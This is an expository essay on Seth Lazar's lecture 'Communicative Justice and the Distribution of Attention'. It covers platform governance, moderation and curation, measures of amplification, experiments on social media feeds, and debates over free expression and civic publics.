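# Seth Lazar's "Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention"

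## The lecture, and how platforms distribute attention

*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* is a lecture in political philosophy by Seth Lazar about the power that social media platforms and search engines hold over public communication, and what it would take to use that power well. Lazar argues that platforms, besides permitting or removing speech, determine the forms in which people can address one another and steer what very large numbers of people notice. He thinks theories of free expression offer little help with either of these last two tasks, and he proposes a theory of "communicative justice" to guide both.

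Lazar wrote mostly about the ethics of war before he turned to computing. He directs the MINT Lab, a research group in the philosophy of AI, and holds professorships at Johns Hopkins University and the Australian National University. He gave the lecture at Stanford on 25 January 2023, as the second of two Tanner Lectures on AI and Human Values. The university announced it as "Communicative Justice and the Political Philosophy of Attention", with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as respondent. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it as an essay, under its present title, in October 2023.

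In October 2024, Lazar posted a revised version of the 2023 essay that discusses "algorithmic intermediaries" instead of digital platforms. He uses the term for computational systems through which people relate to one another. These include search engines and may come to include AI agents. Oxford University Press is to publish both lectures as a book, with commentaries by Narayanan, Marion Fourcade, Joshua Cohen and Renée Jorgensen and a reply by Lazar. The book's working title was *Connected by Code*, and it is now called *The Algorithmic City*. Bibliotekenes, a Norwegian library supplier, expects it on 11 February 2027, with a free digital edition.

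### Governing power and its three tests

The argument relies on the first lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). In it, Lazar defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that constitute an institution or community. A company governs in this sense when it decides who may reply to whom, builds the reply button to match, and suspends people who get around the limit.

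Such power is suspect because it threatens three values. Liberty, as Lazar understands it, is protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Relational equality means living in a society where members and institutions treat every member as a moral equal. Collective self-determination means that people together have real power over the terms of their shared life. If A has power over B, then B risks interference and the two stand in a hierarchy, and if A has power over everyone in a group, the group is not running its own affairs.

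Lazar does not call for abolishing algorithmic power, because users gain too much from these systems to give them up and somebody has to govern how users treat each other. But he thinks good results are not enough to justify this power. He asks what ends it serves, who has the authority to hold it, and what procedures they follow in exercising it. Without procedural limits, even a ruler with good aims could turn on the people below, so they remain at risk. The Facebook Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, shows that an institution can pass some of these tests and fail another. Lazar finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he denies that it has any right to govern because its authority rests on a company's unilateral choice.

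Lazar thinks platforms do badly by all of these standards. They mostly pursue returns for their owners. Decisions are made by capricious proprietors, click-workers in insecure jobs or, at best, councils without democratic authority. They decide in private, with little consistency and little accountability for mistakes.

### Communication and its pathologies

Lazar splits communication into expression and attention. Expression is the creation of meaningful content, in words, images or other artefacts. Attention is directing one's mind to that content and processing it to some degree, whether for a second or an hour. Communication happens when one party expresses themselves and another attends, so a platform can leave a person's expression alone and still largely determine whether communication happens.

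Communication is public when participants cannot reasonably expect it to stay private, and the public sphere is the environment for such communication. Some theorists reserve the term "public sphere" for political discussion. Lazar does not, arguing that people end up using every public medium for politics. For example, people once saw TikTok as a place for entertainment and viral crazes, but it is now a key political channel.

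Lazar sorts the problems into three rough, overlapping categories. Abuse is the use of communication to harm people directly, through harassment or silencing, including individual messages that do harm only as part of a pile-on. Epistemic pollution is anything that makes it harder to form accurate beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, disinformation or networks of fake accounts. Manipulation is influencing people's decisions in ways that compromise their autonomy.

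The category of manipulation is very wide, covering both a recruiter who radicalises one person and perhaps unintended effects on whole populations, such as anxiety about body image or affective polarisation, the dislike that partisans feel for the other side. These wider effects may not be manipulation. People can come to dislike their opponents for reasons they would defend on reflection, in which case nothing has compromised their agency. This matters for interpreting the evidence, because affective polarisation is one of the outcomes researchers measure when they test feeds.

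### Architecture, moderation and curation

Lazar divides platform design into two broad functions, shaping communication and distributing attention. Platforms do much of the shaping through their architecture, which determines whether users must give real names and whether the platform verifies them. It also determines whether people can post long text or only short clips, whether they can edit a post or restrict its audience, and whether others can respond through likes, downvotes, quote-posts, threads or private messages. These design choices limit what users can do without forbidding anything. For example, a platform without quote-posts gives users no button for holding up a stranger's words to a hostile audience.

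Some users will misuse whatever options they have, so platforms also moderate. Lazar defines moderation as action a platform takes to enforce its rules against someone it holds to have broken them. Deleting a post, suspending an account, and keeping a post out of other people's feeds can all be moderation. Curation is when a platform selects and orders what users see for any reason other than enforcing its rules.

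The same act of filtering can therefore be either moderation or curation. Suppose a platform stops recommending a photograph of a road accident. If its rules ban gore and its staff have judged that the poster broke them, this is moderation. If the rules allow the picture and the staff merely think it makes the feed unpleasant, this is curation, even though the poster loses the same audience. But Tarleton Gillespie, as Lazar reads him, treats both cases as moderation because the filtering restricts who can see the post, and James Grimmelmann comes close to treating everything as moderation.

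Lazar's choice makes sense because enforcement accuses someone of something, and an accused person can ask which rule they broke. The drawback is that outsiders can rarely see a platform's reason for a demotion. A company that doesn't want to defend an accusation can call the demotion curation, and the user who lost their audience will have trouble proving otherwise.

### Measuring amplification

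Posting takes almost no effort or money, so attention is scarce, and curation largely determines where it goes. Most feeds depend on a recommender system, software that filters an enormous pool of content down to a shortlist for a particular user and then ranks the shortlist. It uses signals from the architecture, such as a record of what the user has liked before. When it shows one post to many people, and the platform lets them comment and see others commenting, the result is collective attention, in which many people attend to the same thing and know that others are doing so.

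Writers on platforms often call this process "algorithmic amplification", and Lazar objects to both words. Algorithms are never the only cause of amplification. Users also amplify a voice when they follow it, and he calls it debatable whether a chief executive's order to boost particular accounts counts as algorithmic.

"Amplification" is harder to repair because it implies a baseline, and there are several possible ones. One could compare a post's reach with the reach it would have had on a private server, with the reach of the average post, or with the reach it would have had if the platform had made no choices. Lazar doubts that the last comparison makes sense. He gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village shop. Putting up the board amplifies everyone who pins a notice there, compared with having no board. He calls this gathering of an audience passive amplification and sets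 it aside. Active amplification is distributing particular content to members of the audience.

Lazar proposes a scale from zero to one for active amplification. A post scores zero when it is on nobody's shortlist. In his handout, *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention V.2*, he describes this as a post that people see only if they go looking for it. A post scores one when it is at the top of every shortlist. Demotion moves a post down the scale, for instance from everyone's feed to followers' feeds, then to some followers' feeds, then to the author's profile page alone.

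Lazar names the two ingredients, breadth of shortlisting and height of ranking, but gives no formula for combining them. The simplest candidate, which is not his, is a product:

amplification = (share of users shortlisted) × (average rank weight)

A weight of 1 means the top of the list and a weight near 0 means the bottom. On a platform with 1,000 users, a post that goes to all of them at weight 0.1 scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. A post that goes to only 100 of them at weight 1 also scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The first post is so far down everyone's feed that few will scroll to it. The second is at the top of the feed for 100 people, and if they all live in one town, they may be talking about it by evening. The score doesn't include who received the post, so it can't be used to tell whether there was any collective attention. A more sophisticated formula would produce different ties, but it would still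 produce some.

The scale also differs from how researchers measure amplification. They commonly compare a platform's ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows recent posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. That baseline is workable, but it isn't the zero point on Lazar's scale, because a chronological feed already puts a post in every follower's feed.

### Two conjectures about platform design

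Lazar says his argument rests on one or both of two conjectures. The first is that platform design at least partly causes the pathologies. The second is that, whatever caused them, redesigning platforms is an important way to remedy them.

Lazar argues that platforms' rankings favour inflammatory posts because these hold attention, and advertising rewards platforms for holding it. People and businesses that need an audience then learn to produce more inflammatory material. Lazar thinks Fox News did so when it saw how well Breitbart was doing on Facebook. Likes and trending lists can also combine scattered insults into a serious harm, and a feed that reveals the politics of distant acquaintances can sharpen the sense of "us" and "them".

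Lazar knows that this is contested. Some researchers think the damage is overstated, and others blame users. He concedes that the evidence does not generally support the popular stories about echo chambers and filter bubbles. He called the debate about causes "potentially unresolvable" in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. He cut that phrase from the revision, but he mostly avoids the dispute in both versions.

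The second conjecture lets him do so. Governments have to protect people from one another even when the threat is not the government's fault, and Lazar thinks the same holds for whoever governs communication online. Asking users to be kinder is not enough, and even laws about online speech need platforms to implement them.

This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that any repairs must be made through the platforms. Whether a redesigned feed would improve anything is an empirical question, just like whether the old one did harm. Lazar can justify being agnostic about causes only if the evidence on remedies is reasonably good.

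### What experiments on feeds have found

The evidence looked discouraging at first. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content these users saw changed substantially and they engaged less, but the researchers, who published in 2023, detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments on YouTube, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage, that varied how far recommendations leaned to one side. Attitudes moved little. Taken at face value, the YouTube result counts against the first conjecture and the Meta result against both, because if removing the algorithm doesn't change people's attitudes, the algorithm seems neither to have caused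 the damage nor to offer a cure.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains why the Meta result does not show that the algorithm is harmless. Switching a user to a chronological feed leaves much of the algorithm's influence in place. The user keeps a list of followed accounts that years of recommendations may have shaped, and those accounts still reshare posts that the algorithm showed them.

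Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could observe the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

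The effects of switching feeds depended on the direction of the switch. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy priorities and current political questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, leaving it changed none of the political attitudes. This group was much larger, so a shortage of participants is unlikely to explain the lack of change. The better explanation is that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, some users began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic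 feed.

This finding supports the first conjecture by showing that a ranking system can have lasting political effects, but the fit is imperfect. A shift to the right is not in itself abuse, epistemic pollution or manipulation, and on affective polarisation, which Lazar counts as a pathology, Gauthier and colleagues found precisely estimated null effects in both directions. The people whose views the algorithm shifted had also been using a feed that was not X's default, so they may not be typical. The asymmetry is a reason for caution about the second conjecture, because removing a cause late does not necessarily reverse its effects.

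Evidence about what feeds select bears more directly on Lazar's complaint. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then judged the tweets in random order. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile towards political opponents than the recent ones. Users said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer them to the recent political tweets.

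That result is relevant to the first conjecture, but only to how people feel while reading. The researchers did not assign anyone to use either feed over time, so the audit does not show whether the feeling lasts. In an exploratory analysis, they also re-sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and partisan hostility, which favours the second conjecture, though it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

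The most direct test of the second conjecture is a 2025 experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues. They used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds, which changed affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change when they turned X's whole algorithm on or off. The two findings are compatible, since a targeted change to a feed can affect hostility even where the feed as a whole has no measurable effect on it, and this fits Lazar's fallback position rather well. However, Piccardi's team had no access to X's algorithm and could only reorder the posts it had already chosen.

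*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) applies the browser-extension method to Facebook, X and Reddit, testing five alternative rankings, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The team registered engagement in advance as one of its ten main outcomes. Engagement is worth tracking because a company that depends on advertising will resist any fix that drives users away.

In all the randomised trials, nearly everyone the participants talk to stays on the old system, because a trial changes the feeds of only a few thousand people. This limitation matters particularly for Lazar, who thinks most online harms emerge from mass communication and not from any one person's conduct. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead estimates how a whole debate would have looked under a chronological feed. In that analysis, the chronological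 feed consistently makes the debate less segregated, an effect that does not appear in individuals' attitudes. This supports both conjectures, but the estimate depends on how well the analysis captures the way people would have responded.

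## From free expression to communicative justice

Platform companies could tackle each problem as it appears, for example by putting warning labels on false claims and limiting pile-ons, and otherwise carry on as before. Lazar calls this the "whac-a-mole" strategy. He thinks it is necessary, but he gives four reasons why platforms also need a positive ideal to aim at.

Lazar gives several reasons to ask what platforms should aim for, as well as what is wrong with them. The problems may be regular side effects of the goals platforms already pursue, so a company that keeps maximising engagement may produce hostility as fast as its safety staff can remove it. Some repairs also need a goal before they can start, because engineers who stop a recommender system from optimising for engagement have to give it something else to optimise for. Remedies can also conflict. A real-name rule might reduce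 harassment but expose people who have good reasons to hide, and a platform needs a common measure for weighing the two. Finally, Lazar borrows a maxim from Paul Ramsey, a theorist of just war: "what justifies, limits". Knowing what a power is for helps us work out who should hold it and how they may use it.

The point about recommender systems is the hardest to avoid, because a ranking has to order posts by some criterion. Even the ranking by stated preference that Milli and colleagues tried may reduce both hostility and exposure to disagreement, and whether that is an improvement depends on what feeds are for.

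### The negative right to expression

Philosophers who write about public communication usually start from freedom of expression. Lazar divides theories of free expression roughly into two kinds. Theories of negative freedom, which he associates with First Amendment law in the United States, protect individuals from interference with what they express, especially by the state. Theories of positive freedom, which he associates more with European law, include the interests of audiences and bystanders alongside those of the speaker.

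Lazar accepts the negative right and offers a justification for it. He argues that the more someone in fact has sole control over an area of action, the stronger the presumption that they are entitled to that control. Each person alone controls their own body, thoughts and values. These are also central to who the person is, so anyone who claims authority over them is claiming a right to turn that person into someone else. Lazar concludes that the core right to express oneself is as basic as the right to bodily integrity, though it has limits.

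The argument depends mainly on the appeal to identity. Sole control is not enough, since someone who alone knows the password to a family's bank account is not entitled to all the money. A casual repost is less closely connected to a person's identity than a belief is, but Lazar can accept this because he doesn't expect this right to cover everything people do online.

Lazar presents his view as a revival of an approach based on autonomy, which lost favour after the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave up his own early version. Lazar suggests that the critics rejected a sound principle because it could not meet all their ambitions for a theory of communication. This does not fit Scanlon's own explanation. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), Scanlon says his early version concerned the autonomy of audiences. He had argued that people are responsible for their own beliefs,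 so a government may not restrict speech on the ground that hearers will come to believe something false. He now finds that argument "implausibly broad", because as a general rule it would count even against laws on false advertising. His complaint was that the principle ruled out too much. That complaint does not defeat the right Lazar proposes, which belongs to speakers, but Lazar's view is also different from the one Scanlon abandoned.

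### Why platforms cannot just leave people alone

A platform could fully respect the negative right to free expression and still choose from an almost endless range of ways to let people write, reply and find an audience. A single platform can also do little to stop people from expressing themselves. It can keep a message from a particular audience, but the speaker can still say it and may find listeners elsewhere.

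Negative rights also presuppose that the powerful party can choose not to intervene. Lazar compares outside governance of speech to the banks that direct a river, and platforms to the chemical bonds that hold the water molecules together. Speech can exist without outside governance, but online exchange can't exist without some platform design, so platforms can't simply leave it alone.

Lazar imagines a central authority that has to choose a community's language. Without its decision, people could talk only to their immediate families. The authority can adjust the language in fine detail, watch how people use it, and send out updates that everyone adopts at once. It would bear some responsibility for every abuse the language made possible and every achievable benefit it failed to provide. Telling this authority not to interfere would be pointless, because any language it chose would make some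 things easier to say than others. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention V.2*, the authority's language becomes a tool that translates between families' private languages, and whoever runs the tool has the same problem.

The example illustrates well how much a designer has to decide, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect little from free expression. If the authority left out every word for criticising it, it would be suppressing speech by design, and a defender of free speech could object without a new theory. The authority also has a monopoly, whereas people who dislike one platform's reply rules can often post on another. That difference matters for a small forum, but much less for a platform that already has most of the people someone needs to reach.

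Lazar also argues from what communication requires. A person can express herself with little or no help at the time, but to communicate she needs someone to pay attention, and to do it online she also needs an intermediary to carry the message. Because she needs other people's cooperation, a right to be left alone covers only part of what she wants. Lazar thinks the theory must give at least as much weight to positive duties to shape people's options well and distribute attention appropriately as to that right. He grants that offline speech also depends on something social, namely language, but points out that nobody controls a natural language the way a company controls its platform.

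Lazar adds that too much emphasis on negative freedom has probably made online communication worse. Giving all users more freedom also gives more to those who deceive and abuse others, and companies can claim that their design decisions are protected speech.

### Would a broader theory of expression be enough?

Positive freedom of expression looks better suited to the task, and Lazar thinks its defenders are heading in the right direction. But he objects to both "expression" and "freedom".

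Lazar argues that any right speakers have to reach an audience is a right to communicate. Protecting audiences from misinformation is also about communication, since a lie does no harm if nobody hears it. He imagines two designs for the digital public sphere that limit and support everyone's freedom of expression to the same degree, but encourage different ways of talking, give speakers different audiences and distribute attention differently. Someone who cared only about freedom of expression would have to be indifferent between them. Lazar is not, because he also cares about equality, collective self-government and the other interests that communication serves. In the handout he says that stretching free expression to cover all this "seems like false advertising".

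A defender of free expression can reply that theories based on interests have addressed these issues for decades. Since the late 1970s, Scanlon has distinguished three groups of interests. Participants need access to means of expression, audiences need information and opinion, and third parties benefit from living in a society with healthy politics and a vibrant culture. Joshua Cohen, one of the commentators on Lazar's book, offered a similar list in 1993. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* lists his three interests as declaring one's views, working out how to live by talking with others, and having access to information. Lazar notes that his own categories overlap quite well with Scanlon's.

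When applied to these writers, the objection to the word "expression" is mostly about labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers mostly treat "freedom of expression" and "freedom of communication" as equivalent. Scanlon even counts an audience's interest in being free from "noise" and cacophony, which is close to a concern about attention. Cohen has also moved towards Lazar's vocabulary. In their chapter *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, he and the political scientist Archon Fung call for "equal, substantive communicative freedom".

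The more substantial difference is in how the interests are used. Scanlon uses them mainly to decide how to limit the powers of government, and individuals' rights to speak and publish are the "negative space" that those limits leave. He also thinks that rights alone are unlikely to promote the underlying interests fully. An engineer may have to choose between two rankings that violate no one's rights, and then needs guidance on which better promotes those interests.

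An interest theorist can ask how each ranking affects speakers, audiences and bystanders. But a ranking will serve some people much better than others, so the theorist must also say how to share the benefits fairly and who is entitled to decide. A theory that answers those questions is largely about equality and authority, and Lazar has a good case that "freedom of expression" is a misleading name for it.

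### Why call it justice?

Lazar gives three reasons for choosing "justice". The simplest is that attention is scarce, and distributing a scarce resource among moral equals is a problem of justice. He also argues that justice applies whenever moral equals cooperate to achieve something they could not achieve alone, because cooperation calls for restraint and creates benefits and burdens that people can share well or badly. Public communication is cooperation of this kind. Finally, he reads John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as treating justice less as a separate value than as the best balance among more basic ones, and he wants a similar balance between individual freedom, relational equality and collective self-determination.

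Scarcity is the weakest of these grounds. A popular person's friends may compete for her attention, but she does not owe them equal shares. The case is different online because a company directs the attention of millions of people who never agreed on how it should do so. The argument from cooperation is stronger because it also explains why the burdens matter. When a platform leaves people to deal with harassment by blocking their harassers one at a time, the victims have to do the work of keeping the platform tolerable.

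Lazar considers the worry that he is contributing to "justice inflation", in which people invoke the urgency of justice for lesser concerns. He replies that "justice" can mean either a set of minimum standards below which no society may fall or an ideal that institutions might never reach, and that he means the ideal. This answers the charge, but the drawback is that a platform can fall short of communicative justice in this sense without denying anyone the minimum they are owed. A regulator deciding what to forbid would still need to know which failures do deny people that minimum.

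### What people gain from communicating

Lazar calls the goods that communication serves "communicative interests". Scanlon sorts interests by whether they belong to speakers, audiences or third parties, which helps when one person's speech threatens another. Lazar sorts them by kind instead, since people online keep changing roles or occupy several at once.

Some kinds of communication are valuable in themselves. Most people who express themselves hope for an audience, and receiving one is a minimal acknowledgement that they belong to the moral community. Sustained attention also shows esteem, which Lazar does not think everyone is owed. He puts most weight on two-way conversation, in which people respond to each other and create something together. Even a silly conversation can be worth having for this reason, although cooperation does not redeem an evil purpose.

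People also have an interest in others communicating with them as equals. This means doing more than noticing that someone has spoken, but it doesn't require admiring what they say. Lazar thinks this interest is especially important because speaking takes little effort. Most members of a modern society affect one another physically only in limited ways, but they can speak to almost anyone, so much of their treatment of each other as equals or inferiors happens in speech.

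Communication is also a means to other goods, and Lazar picks out four. It gives people knowledge, including moral insight and an understanding of their own society. They need it to coordinate through plans, promises and consent. It helps them form an identity, and he credits social media with helping members of minorities find each other and reach a shared understanding of who they are. The fourth good is entertainment, which he refuses to treat as a separate and lesser matter. It too raises questions of justice, such as which groups appear in it and how.

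Lazar doesn't weight these interests, which is awkward because he wanted a positive ideal partly to help with trade-offs. Suppose a video delights millions of people and misinforms a few thousand. It serves one interest and harms another, and we can't tell from the list alone whether a platform should recommend it.

### Civic robustness

People enjoy collective goods as members of a group. Lazar's example is national self-determination. All Australians benefit from their country's self-determination, including those who did nothing to secure it, but none could enjoy it alone. The collective good he considers most important for communicative justice is civic robustness, an idea he develops from the American philosopher John Dewey.

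In *The Public and Its Problems*, written in the 1920s, Dewey argued that private decisions inevitably have harmful effects on outsiders. The people affected have a common interest in controlling those effects, and they become a public when they unite to do so. Industrialisation had spread such effects much further without equally increasing people's ability to find each other and respond.

Lazar makes three changes to this account. First, he thinks the exercise of power, especially governing power, calls for a public whether or not it has yet done harm. Second, he thinks there should be a public wherever anyone holds such power, including in universities, employers and multinational companies as well as the nation-state. He cites the "techlash", the public reaction against large technology companies, which he believes contributed to new regulation in the European Union. Third, he follows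 the political theorist Iris Marion Young in wanting publics to produce new ideas as well as complaints. He calls these groups civic publics. A public sphere is civically robust to the extent that it helps effective civic publics form in response to governing power.

Such publics can expose and criticise what the powerful do, which gives members of the public some power over those who have power over them. They also prepare people for collective action by showing them who else is willing to act. Membership must be open to everyone with a claim to take part. If one sect organises so well that officials serve only its interests, Lazar says it has merely captured power for itself.

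### Why it is not the same as democracy

Lazar distinguishes holding rulers to account from ruling. A civic public can criticise a decision and propose a better one, but it needs material power to carry anything out. He thinks a healthy democracy could lack civic robustness if its government ran well under strong procedural limits and its citizens disagreed only mildly, and that a monarchy could have a lively public sphere in which people criticised the ruler and suggested ideas that the government took up. His own university is not democratic, and he is not sure it should be, but he wants its staff and students to be able to challenge those who run it.

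The democratic case is the less convincing of the two. A contented country may have no active civic publics even though they would form quickly if the government misbehaved. On Lazar's definition, that country seems to have civic robustness but little occasion to use it. To separate the two ideals, he needs a democracy whose citizens could not organise even if they had reason to.

The monarchy shows that people can hold a ruler to account without ruling, but their ability to do so is fragile, because a monarch who can close the newspapers and platforms may tolerate criticism only while it suits him.

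Separating the two ideals is still useful in practice. Democracies may be in trouble for reasons that have little to do with social media, and Lazar agrees that it would be a mistake to make platforms responsible for fixing American democracy. But he can hold them responsible for whether people can find each other, exchange reliable information and challenge those in power.

### Four conditions for a civic public

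Members of a civic public need accurate information about what powerful people are doing and with what effects. Lazar argues that it is not enough for only some of them to have it, because they cannot act together if the others are easily misled. They also need to know that the others are reasonably well informed. If people believe, even wrongly, that their fellow citizens have been systematically deceived, they may lose the trust that joint action requires. Lazar concludes that platforms should reward informative journalism, and that platforms and society probably have special obligations to repair the harm social media has done to the news industry. His argument also implies that exaggerated warnings about misinformation could do some of the same damage as misinformation.

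People also need privacy. Lazar borrows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a public sphere depends on a protected private one, where people can form ideas and alliances before they defend them openly. He concludes that communicative justice requires access to end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which even the company carrying a message cannot read it.

The members of a public must then be able to find each other, which depends crucially on how attention is distributed. When many people pay attention to an abuse of power, they can see who might act with them. Collective attention can also turn a crowd against an individual. And people who find each other may still achieve little. Lazar cites Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who studies protest, for the point that movements that began on Twitter have often been ineffective.

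Lazar's most important condition is that the public holds together. Its members must tolerate each other well enough to deliberate, and when they disagree, they must commit to a fair decision procedure before they know who will win. To do this, they must trust that the losers will keep their word. Lazar suspects that platforms may do best to encourage these attitudes indirectly. The experiment by Piccardi's team is relevant here because moving hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, though people can feel warmer towards opponents without trusting them to accept defeat.

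### Should people argue from the common good?

Cohen and Fung want more from participants than toleration and trust. They think a democratic public sphere needs widely shared norms and dispositions as well as rights and opportunities. Lazar describes one such norm, which nobody would enforce as a rule: people should justify their proposals to others by appeal to a common good, instead of just trying to gather enough support to override their opponents.

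Lazar objects that skill at presenting one's case in this way is poor evidence of a reasonable position or of civic virtue, and may only show that someone is clever with words. People with privilege will generally find the norm easier to meet than those trying to overturn that privilege. He also thinks the norm is unnecessary, since people can hold power to account together if they tolerate each other and trust each other to honour joint decisions.

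Cohen and Fung offer a good reply in lines that Lazar quotes. They say civility means being prepared to explain how basic democratic values support the laws one favours, and to listen to others and accommodate their reasonable views. It is "not a matter of politeness or respect for conventional norms", and it does not require agreement on the common good. A furious protester can meet this standard, unlike a courteous official who refuses to give reasons. The philosopher David Estlund similarly holds, in *Deliberation Down and Dirty*, that moral standards of civility leave room for disruptive and even illegal expression.

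The norm may also protect the people Lazar is worried about. A majority with enough votes doesn't need to explain itself, so expecting it to give reasons most helps those it could outvote. Lazar relies on a similar idea when he says that a sectarian group serving only itself adds nothing to civic robustness. He also accepts that participants should not reject each other's equal standing or discount each other's interests, though he thinks they can respect that limit without appealing to a common good.

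Part of his objection still holds, because explaining a demand in terms of shared values is a skill that education distributes unequally. How much this matters depends on who applies the norm. A platform that ranked posts by the quality of their public reasoning would probably favour educated users, and its mistakes would affect everyone. The risk is smaller when people apply the norm to themselves. This is closer to the proposal of Cohen and Fung (2023) in *Democratic responsibility in the digital public sphere*, where they call on participants to deepen their own sense of responsibility for how communication proceeds.

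## What platforms should promote, limit and share fairly

People disagree about why communication matters, so a list of communicative interests isn't enough to decide what a feed should favour. Lazar rejects maximising the total satisfaction of those interests, because users are moral equals who have claims to fair treatment even when it lowers the total. He wants an aim that people with very different outlooks could accept.

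### Company judgement, user preferences and chronological feeds

A platform could act on its own view of what is good for its users. Lazar objects that a private company would then decide what deserves everyone's attention. The platform could instead give people what they want, on the view that people are the best judges of their own interests. Lazar replies that platforms have already tried this by optimising for engagement, which led to the present problems. Users' preferences also come partly from the platforms they use, so a company may be satisfying tastes it created.

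The complaint about engagement applies only to revealed preferences, meaning what people click on and linger over. Milli and colleagues built a different ranking from what users said they wanted, so a platform can respect preferences without optimizing for engagement. The objection that platforms create tastes is harder to answer, because years on a platform may also affect how someone answers a survey. But families, schools and newspapers shape preferences too, and we don't usually think this entitles others to ignore those preferences.

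The third answer is a chronological feed, which orders posts without judging their merits. Lazar sees a moral advantage in this, since people who decide what is good for others place themselves above those others. But he thinks the disadvantages outweigh it. Users have to do the filtering themselves, and the platform can do less to hold back harmful posts and can't direct many people's attention to the same abuse of power. The platform also still makes value judgements in the rest of its design and in its moderation.

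Lazar somewhat overstates how much collective attention we would lose with chronological feeds. *Democracy Needs Reach* (Brown, 2026) explains that posts also spread when users reshare them, so a story can reach a huge audience without any recommender system. A chronological platform gives up the power to choose which stories reach that audience, and someone who distrusts the platform's owner may be glad of that. Lazar thinks we should give up this power only if we are convinced that nobody can use it appropriately, so his case against chronological feeds depends partly on finding someone fit to use it.

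### Goods that people want whatever else they want

Lazar concentrates on what Rawls called primary goods, which benefit people whatever their other goals. He thinks that civic robustness, knowledge, coordination and the chance to form an identity clearly qualify, and that a vibrant creative economy is a borderline case. Recognition, conversation and equal treatment are less obviously primary goods, but he connects them to what Rawls called the social bases of self-respect and notes that they matter to people on both the left and the right.

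Lazar admits that this will not produce neutrality. People who agree that deception is bad will still disagree about which posts are deceptive, and critics have long accused Rawls of favouring some ways of life. Lazar thinks platforms should be as pluralist as they can, and that democratic authorisation must supply the justification that is still missing.

He also wants platforms to turn these interests into measurable targets and adjust their designs as results come in. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attempt. The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expresses, using a psychological theory of 19 basic human values such as caring and achievement. They then re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by the weight each person gave those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants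 could tell the re-ranked feed from the ordinary one, but less easily when it combined more values.

That is a problem for Lazar, who names nine things to design for, from esteem to entertainment. If users can't recognise what a feed is promoting, they will find it hard to tell whether the platform is doing what it promised. A post that expresses caring also may not make anyone's life better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* measured effects on people. Across 9,386 users over six months, its five rankings together reduced affective polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations. The team found no effect on news knowledge or well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

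### Are laws and cities any more neutral?

In his first lecture, Lazar argued that neutrality is harder for platforms than for states, because a state can set some starting conditions by law and then stop intervening, while a platform has to design every option its users have. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, disputes that platforms and states differ in this way. Her commentary mainly addresses the first lecture, but it also bears on the second lecture's contrast between riverbanks and chemical bonds.

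Jørgensen points out that some options, such as being married or having a credit record, exist only because an institution creates them. A legal system can deny people these options without forbidding anything. Until 1974, for example, women in the United States were not eligible for credit in their own names. Physical cities are not neutral either, because benches, underpasses and pavements have to take some form, and no form serves everyone equally well.

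She also thinks Lazar exaggerates how much a platform endorses, because a company that lets people post text is not endorsing every sentence they write. This is a good point about architecture, but it is weaker against recommender systems, which rank posts. It applies better to a chronological feed, which is closer to simply letting people post.

If Jørgensen is right, Lazar's contrast between platforms and states is weaker, but he can keep his conclusion, since she too prefers pluralism to neutrality. They disagree more about the role of the governed, who Jørgensen says need "appropriate influence on selecting and augmenting the rules". Lazar first looks for goods that most people could accept and then asks for democratic authorisation. Jørgensen observes that constraints of this kind are hard to see for anyone they don't affect, which is a reason to involve people sooner. A designer who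 has never needed an option may not notice that it is missing.

### When platforms may limit speech

Platforms also have to prevent some communication. Lazar thinks existing theories of free speech mostly show what the limits should be, once we adjust for what is at stake. Losing an audience and a place in some civic publics, which a platform can impose on a speaker, is less serious than losing property or liberty, which a state can impose. He also thinks the two differ in kind, because a state that silences someone may violate a right against interference, whereas a platform that removes a post is refusing to help, and people usually have weaker claims to help than to being left alone.

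*Understanding Free Speech as a Two-Way Right* gives a reason to doubt the second difference. Chan compares free speech to the right to marry, which guarantees nobody a spouse but lets two willing people marry. On this view, free speech protects people's right to communicate with each other, so a platform that separates a speaker from willing followers seems to interfere with them. Lazar could reply that a hotel that refuses to host a wedding has not forbidden the marriage, but this reply works only if the speaker and followers can reach each other elsewhere.

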